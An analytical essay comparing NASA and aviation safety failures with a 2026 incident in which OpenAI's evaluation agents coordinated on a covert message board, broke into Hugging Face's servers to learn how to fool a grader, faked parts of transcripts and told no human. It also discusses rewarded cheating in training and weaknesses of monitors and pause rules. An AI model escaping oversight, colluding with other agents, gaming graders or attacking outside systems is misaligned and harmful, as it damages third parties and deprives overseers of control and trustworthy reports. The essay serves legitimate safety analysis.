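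The responders then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter limits, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. By the next day agents were on the internet again and had started a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its production servers, and copied private data and source code.

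Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16 without naming a culprit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the shared service, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the evaluations. On July 20 they worked out that OpenAI's own agents were behind the breach. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

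In early July, OpenAI's responders fixed the flaw the agents had used but did not address the agents' willingness to look for flaws, much as NASA closed its 1983 foam anomaly by repairing the tiles.

### Why the agents joined in

This account of what the agents did comes mostly from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

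Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task they could not do. In ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness, and in many of the tasks the flag cannot be reached that way. The agents soon worked out the flags by other means. But they had read the published description of the test and believed that a grader would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it.

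OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in their flags, but many spent days on an attack that could not raise their scores.

Many of the agents knew they were out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In one exception, an agent read the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and did not take part. In another, an agent vetoed a proposal to email a stranger for access to a dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

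An agent that had told itself not to harm real systems paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Thiokol's managers also withdrew an objection under pressure, but they took half an hour to do so.

No agent told a human about the misbehaviour. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering it. Some of those agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report and did not look for one.

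### What training had rewarded

OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. Unlike the crew of Flight 1420, who had too little time to think, these agents seem to have become more likely to break the rules when they had more time, perhaps only because they had longer to run out of legitimate approaches.

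The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. If they are right, agents must have found another way to pass at least 70 or so of the tasks that OpenAI counts as solved. Good scores on this test may therefore have hidden cheating well before July.

Training had rewarded rule-breaking more directly. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time. The interface did not allow this, so the agent took control of the machine, changed the time there, and was also rewarded. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often as training went on. OpenAI says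 this may have contributed to how the model behaved in July.

People at NASA accepted departures from the standard, whereas in these training runs an automatic grader accepted departures without detecting them. Training then made the behavior more likely in later runs.

The model that started the July message board had also trained while the earlier board existed. Rebuilding the service erased the messages but not whatever the model had learned from using them.

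### The staff and the agents, tested separately

The five tests applied earlier to the shuttle decisions give different answers for OpenAI's staff and for its agents.

| Question | OpenAI's staff | The agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the standard move between operations? | Not on record. Isolation was still the rule in July, and staff tried to restore it | Partly. Training rewarded some cheating, but the instructions for each run still set limits |
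| Would a newcomer holding the original standard have stopped? | Probably on June 27. Probably not on July 7, without knowing about the message board | Mostly not. Most agents that found the board during the attack joined in |
| Did past successes or the present plan supply the reason to go on? | Unknown | The wish to beat the grader, and other agents' successes |
| Was there time to reconsider? | Yes, six weeks between the first sighting and the restart | Yes, many ran for days |
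| Did the deciders see themselves departing from a standard? | Unknown | Often |

OpenAI's staff are hard to judge because the company has published what they did but little about why. The advice of June 27 is the closest thing in the record to a decision to fly with a known anomaly. But on July 5, responders acted as if the original standard still applied, treating the agents' administrator access as a security incident and shutting the service down.

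The newcomer test works badly for July 7. A strict newcomer that day would have heard about a software flaw, a repair and a clean rebuild, and would probably have restarted the evaluations too. The newcomer in the test has the same facts as the insiders and differs only in standards, but the people leading OpenAI's response seem to have lacked the facts.

Each agent was a newcomer, starting with no memory and with instructions to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined the attack. Participation had been about 20 percent until one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The pilots near Dallas who followed one another into storms behaved similarly.

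The 90 percent figure has the same weakness as the accident record in aviation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators' transcripts cover only those that used the message board. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so most of the agents in the transcripts had already left the intended path. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how a typical agent would have behaved.

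Normalization of deviance doesn't fit the agents well, because they often said in their reasoning that they were departing from a standard. Plan continuation doesn't fit well either, because they had given up their original plan. One noted that its task had been an exploit challenge and that it had since "diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Some risked or ended their own runs to learn something about the grader for the other agents. They kept trying to beat the test and, increasingly, to help the group.

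### Three explanations of the staff's decisions

OpenAI may have gone through normalization of deviance in six weeks instead of several years. Staff saw agents cross a boundary in May and again in June, nothing terrible followed, and the runs continued. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem that it works on constantly, so a team that saw agents cheat every day might have treated the message board as one more cheat, which Vaughan would call a routine signal.

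But normalization depends on people repeatedly noticing a departure and accepting it, not on the number of runs. The record contains perhaps two occasions before July when people did so. They seem to have involved different people, and nobody is known to have told the others that agents messaging one another was acceptable. The case for normalization would be much stronger if messages from that May showed staff calling the behavior normal.

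The June 27 decision looks more like a crew continuing a flight. A run was under way, responders had a reason to stop it, and they let it go on. Of Orasanu and Martin's two kinds of error, the responders seem more likely to have misread the situation than to have chosen the wrong response to it. They apparently did not know that the agents had administrator control, and they may have thought the activity was safely inside the research network. This explanation covers only the eight days until July 5, because the July restart was a new decision, made after a stop and a repair, when no run was under way.

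A failure to pass on warnings explains the restart better. The internal team knew something in May and the responders knew something on June 27, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed when OpenAI repaired the service on July 5 and 6. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," according to WIRED. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view in its title.

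Headlines tended to treat OpenAI as if everyone there knew the same things. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate in that somebody at OpenAI saw the signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* went further and said that the company knew in late May. According to OpenAI, one team knew, but its information did not reach the people who had to decide in July.

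This is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy, though OpenAI's leaders seem to have had less information than NASA's, most of whom at least knew that the O-rings eroded. OpenAI's leaders had a motive to say they had not known, as did the NASA officials who said after Challenger that they had not known how bad the joint was.

OpenAI says that those leaders did not know of the message board, and also that they did not grasp the significance of agents communicating. If the main obstacle was that they did not know, an email in May might have been enough to prevent the breach. If it was that they did not grasp the significance, they might have read the email and restarted the evaluations anyway. As an outsider, I find the first explanation slightly more plausible because they responded firmly to the intrusion they found on July 5. However, they understood intrusions, whereas nobody had much experience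 of agents that organized themselves.

On present evidence, lost warnings best explain the July restart, and plan continuation explains the advice of June 27. Neither explains why the team that saw the message board in May did not raise an alarm. Normalization of deviance might, and it remains a possible explanation mainly for that reason.

### What the records leave out

WIRED asked OpenAI why staff who knew about the board apparently had not told the executives in charge of security. A spokesperson repeated that earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response and said work on coordination was continuing. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents in training and evaluation. It has not explained why its monitors of agents' reasoning, which already covered many training runs, did not cover these evaluations. It estimates its current monitors would have alerted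 staff more than a day before the breach.

The outside investigators could not fill these gaps. They looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, its safeguards, the earlier incidents in training and whether this was part of a wider pattern. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI could redact confidential material, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

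Their evidence also has weaknesses. They relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They caught it making mistakes and siding with the agents under study. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, those agents had also faked parts of the record, apparently in small tests.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of ignoring obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but a problem is easier to foresee if every lab has identified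 it.

Whether a danger was foreseeable is also a separate question from whether people had normalized it, because people can sincerely stop seeing a danger that an outsider would spot at once. And hindsight makes the signs in May look clearer than they were, since anyone reading about the message board now knows what agents later used it for.

The most useful evidence in the lawsuit may be the number of incidents. Smalley reports that, according to the state, OpenAI officials said the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". Without dates, this count could be evidence for or against normalization. After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for misbehavior. If that search uncovered most of the 80, staff could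 not have grown used to them beforehand. If staff knew about most of them before July and kept starting new runs, normalization would become the best explanation.

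## Which safeguards work against each pattern?

To counter normalization of deviance, an organization needs someone with no stake in the schedule who can hold it to its original standard between operations. To counter plan continuation, it needs to agree on limits before an operation starts, because there may be no time to argue during it. Either safeguard can fail when used against the other pattern. The best-documented example is NASA, which reformed itself after Challenger and then lost Columbia in much the same way.

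### What NASA changed after Challenger

The Rogers Commission mostly blamed flawed decisions and poor communication. According to Vaughan, NASA did much of what the Commission asked. The managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA reviewed its whole list of critical parts, fixed what it could, and began recording every anomaly so that staff could follow trends. Working engineers, who had attended only the lower-level readiness reviews, could now take part in reviews at every level. Astronauts joined management and signed the final approval to launch.

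The Commission also wanted a headquarters safety office with its own funding and direct authority over every safety unit in the agency. NASA created the office, but each center's safety staff still reported to that center's director and got their funding from the programs they were checking.

Replacing managers does little if the new ones inherit the same standard, but the habit of blaming individuals persisted at NASA. After Columbia, Vaughan briefed officials at headquarters on how to change the agency's culture. Two of them compared two engineers, one from Challenger and one from Columbia, who had fought to prevent the accidents but backed off when managers resisted. The officials asked why replacing those engineers wasn't the solution.

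### Why the pattern came back

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had cut its safety staff to save money, on the assumption that contractors would take over the work. One person held at least three safety jobs at once. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, unlike the "silent safety" system of 1986. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the Challenger teleconference that year. Safety representatives did attend the 2003 meetings about Columbia's foam strike, but they "simply listened and concurred". They depended on the program for their budgets and could not run their own tests.

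The pressure to fly also returned. Vaughan describes a burst of funding after Challenger, followed by budget cuts and a new goal, building the space station. She doubts that NASA simply forgot its lessons, because the White House and Congress kept setting goals that the budget did not cover. If she is right, NASA could not have solved the problem alone, however well it redesigned its reviews.

The reforms also made staff more confident that the system was safe, because so much had changed. After Challenger, NASA had introduced the label "in-family" for familiar problems so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. As a result, familiar problems, including foam strikes, got less. Even after Columbia, many people at NASA saw no parallel with Challenger, because they thought the agency had become a different place.

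The reforms may still have helped. Vaughan points out that a second accident draws attention away from the mistakes that the reforms prevented. The shuttle had one loss in its first 25 flights and then flew 87 times safely. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about 3 percent, so the risk had probably fallen. The cause may have been the redesigned booster joint rather than the new reviews.

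### An authority with no schedule to meet

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the program had been setting its own standards, and recommended giving that power to a new technical authority, which would control all technical requirements and decide on any waivers. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." SpaceNews reported that the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, wanted a permanent process because he expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months.

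NASA began building a new safety center before the Board published its report, and then found that the Board had wanted something different. The center did take on a job well suited to countering normalization of deviance. Vaughan writes that it was to review anomalies from the start of the shuttle program and check whether engineers had been right to clear them.

NASA's efforts to change its culture went less well. In December 2003 it gave contractors about three weeks to submit proposals, later adding ten days. It wanted data showing cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years. Vaughan saw NASA's deadline-driven culture in this request. The winning company surveyed staff, 40 percent of whom replied, and then trained managers to listen and engineers to speak up. This training might have helped Boisjoly or the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's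 wing. It would have done little about foam, which hardly anyone worried about before that flight.

NASA had set up the technical authority by 2005. Its chief engineer named experienced specialists as "warrant holders" for each major system and engineering field. They did not report to program managers, and headquarters paid for their work from a common fund. On questions of human safety, they had the same authority as a program manager and could take a dispute to headquarters. The task group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight thought the new authority met the intent of the Board's recommendations, according to its assessment published by SpaceRef.

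About a year later, NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, began to replace the arrangement by moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at each center. This kept the core of the Board's proposal, that program managers could not change the requirements for safe operation. But the engineers who held the authority now also worked on the projects they were judging, which gave them better knowledge of the hardware and probably made them less independent.

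The shuttle flew 22 more times, all safely, before it retired in 2011. By the arithmetic used earlier for Challenger, that record rules out only a risk above about 13 percent per flight, so it cannot show whether the authority worked.

Boeing's 2024 Starliner flight gives more reason for doubt. The capsule lost five thrusters and briefly lost some control near the space station with two astronauts aboard, and NASA eventually brought it home without them. The investigation found that leadership at NASA and Boeing was "overly risk-tolerant" (Michigan Public, 2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue."

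NASA's outside safety panel criticized the agency for not declaring a mishap or a close call during the flight. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that this left staff confused about who was responsible for the risk. The panel also thought that buying Starliner as a commercial service had weakened NASA's technical oversight. NASA's release on the panel's report lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel's principles for technical authority include independence from cost and schedule pressure. The Board had asked for the same independence 22 years earlier.

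### Limits fixed in advance

An independent authority is too slow to help a crew that has only minutes or seconds to decide. At Little Rock, the mistaken wind reading came about three minutes before touchdown, and at Bedford the pilots had about 11 seconds to stop. An authority can only help such crews by setting a limit beforehand, such as a maximum crosswind, and making sure they know it.

When a limit is set in advance, crossing it is reason enough to stop, and nobody has to prove that continuing is dangerous. NASA had a wind limit for Challenger, but Thiokol's engineers had to propose and defend a temperature limit in a single evening. Vaughan (2024) explains in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that they were rushing to settle the matter before crews began fueling the shuttle at about 12:30 a.m. They sent their charts without discussing them all together, and some of the data contradicted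 the 53°F limit. If they had started a week earlier, they could have fixed the charts or chosen a better limit.

A limit does not help a crew that gets it wrong. The pilots of Flight 1420 disagreed about their limit and put the manual away. Someone also has to decide in advance how people will raise objections. The Board found that the Challenger teleconference had no ground rules, so the participants fell back on the habits of a formal readiness review. Vaughan adds that Thiokol's engineers didn't know that many people at the other two sites supported them and were preparing to cancel the launch. Asking each person by name might have revealed this.

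Limits work badly against normalization when the people who want to continue can also change them. If they loosen a limit after every success, it only reflects which risks have not yet led to failure. Mulloy's launch constraint on the nozzle joint was fixed in advance, but he waived it for every flight.

Both safeguards are therefore needed. Someone outside the program should decide where the limit is and whether to move it, and the people running the operation should apply it without asking permission. The Challenger decision allowed time for both, since the call lasted two and a half hours and an authority with power over waivers could have joined, but no one invited it.

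### How air traffic controllers object

Vaughan later studied air traffic control as an example of an organization that mostly gets safety right. She watched controllers at work in four facilities around Boston between 2000 and 2002 and returned in 2017. Like NASA, the system was short of money and had to keep to a schedule, but it had not repeatedly caused disasters as NASA had.

Vaughan attributes much of the difference to how people disagree. NASA's engineers settled disputes with numbers and passed one agreed answer up the hierarchy. Controllers worked side by side in small teams and argued while the airplanes were moving. A controller whose airspace was full could answer "unable" when a colleague tried to hand over an airplane, and the colleague had to hold it. The controller didn't have to prove that accepting it would cause a collision. This is a good safeguard against plan continuation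 because someone with a different view of the situation can interrupt the plan within seconds.

Controllers could also change how the system worked. They had a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to help design new technology and procedures. In 2004 the FAA moved Boston's radar controllers and a smaller group from Manchester, New Hampshire, into one large new control room. Controllers who had sat side by side could no longer hear each other, and supervisors couldn't reach them quickly. The Manchester staff were paid Boston salaries before they could handle Boston's airspace, and the first two to train for it failed.

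Managers, union representatives and controllers from both groups formed a committee, whose members quarreled at first. The committee split the supervisors' area into two smaller circles with more exits, divided the airspace into north and south, and tied pay to the difficulty of the airspace each person could work. The FAA later used the merged facility as a model for others.

The controllers had long adapted national rules to local conditions, which resembles Snook's practical drift. But in Iraq each group changed its practice without the others noticing, while in Boston the people affected argued about the changes and then wrote them down together. That openness probably made the difference, although two cases can't establish this. Controllers also handle familiar airplanes thousands of times, so they can learn from small failures as shuttle engineers could not.

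Air traffic control had its own disaster in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had already come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years. Controllers could correct problems inside their own facility, but they had not removed a danger built into the routes.

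### Sorting the measures for AI agents

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced measures that mostly deal with problems during a run. Its monitors check agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. When the report came out, OpenAI was still building a system to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responded.

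The new 30-minute rule requires responders to justify continuing a run. The responders on June 27 couldn't have called what they found a false alarm, so under this rule they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as serious enough.

Other measures address the warnings that never reached the right people. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviors that staff must report upward, including unauthorized coordination between agents. If that list had existed in May, the team that saw the first message board would have had to report it. OpenAI will also name the teams that must take part in a response and say who may pause an activity or approve restarting it.

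In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett and his colleagues mainly propose safeguards against normalization. They argue that adding rules is unlikely to be enough, because organizations drift while following their rules. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that ships products, and outside evaluators to be able to work without a developer's cooperation. They also want companies to treat earlier safe releases as "precedent rather than proof".

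| Measure | Proposed by | What it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | OpenAI | Plan continuation | Staff get used to dismissing alerts |
| A list of behaviors that staff must report | OpenAI | Lost warnings | Agents do something that isn't on the list |
| Named people who approve restarts | OpenAI | Lost warnings, and normalization to some extent | They compare each restart with the last one |
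| Safety staff independent of product releases | Barkett and colleagues | Normalization | The company cuts their budget |
| New safety evidence for every model | Barkett and colleagues | Normalization | The company accepts weaker evidence each time |
| Written answers to safety objections | Barkett and colleagues | Lost warnings and normalization | The answers become a formality |
| Releases in stages, each needing evidence of safety | Barkett and colleagues | Both patterns | The company loosens the criteria between stages |

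OpenAI has some oversight that could work against normalization. An internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the plan. OpenAI also intends to set thresholds for when to stop a training run, when to fix a problem during the run, and when to fix it before the next run. But the company writes those thresholds and can change them, as NASA's program could change its launch constraints.

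### Comparing with the first anomaly

Neither set of proposals requires measuring each anomaly against the original standard as well as the last accepted one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm goes off when agents break a rule at least 1.5 times as often as in the previous month. If violations rise by 40 percent a month, the alarm never goes off, even though violations are about 57 times as common after a year. If the alarm compared each month with the first one instead, it would go off after two months.

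If the original standard is wrong, the organization should change it before the next run. Someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should make the change and give a reason other than that nothing bad has happened yet. Similarly, NASA's safety panel wants any event that threatens a spaceflight crew to be declared a mishap or close call automatically. Staff would then have to record the event before they could explain it away.

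Vaughan suggests bringing in outside observers to study an organization's culture and replacing them every year, before they come to share its assumptions. An AI company could do this with little effort using its logs. It could give a new reviewer the original rules and a sample of recent runs, without the earlier decisions to accept them, and count how many the reviewer would have stopped. The reviewer would be answering the newcomer question from the shuttle tests, but before an accident. The company would still have to heed the reviewer's findings, and Vaughan notes that NASA had a pattern of disregarding outside experts.

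### Evidence that the measures work

Most of the evidence for OpenAI's measures comes from replaying the July incident. OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, which is encouraging, but the people who improved the monitors knew what they had to catch. Earlier detection also wouldn't have changed the June 27 decision unless the rule for responding had changed too.

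OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the largest effect reported for these measures. This protection has limited use in tests like the one in July because the company deliberately switches off some safeguards to find out what a model can do. Also, if a company runs a hundred times as many agents, a rate one hundredth as high produces the same number of incidents.

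The 30-minute rule may weaken with use. If staff receive 20 serious alerts a day and only one a month is real, they will dismiss about 600 false alarms for every real one, and will probably start to accept weaker evidence as conclusive. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that followed a run of harmless ones. OpenAI is adding automated probes to test whether its technical controls work, and it could also test its staff by planting realistic alerts. If the share of unplanted alerts that end in a pause falls over time, the planted ones would show whether the monitors were raising more false alarms or the staff had become more tolerant.
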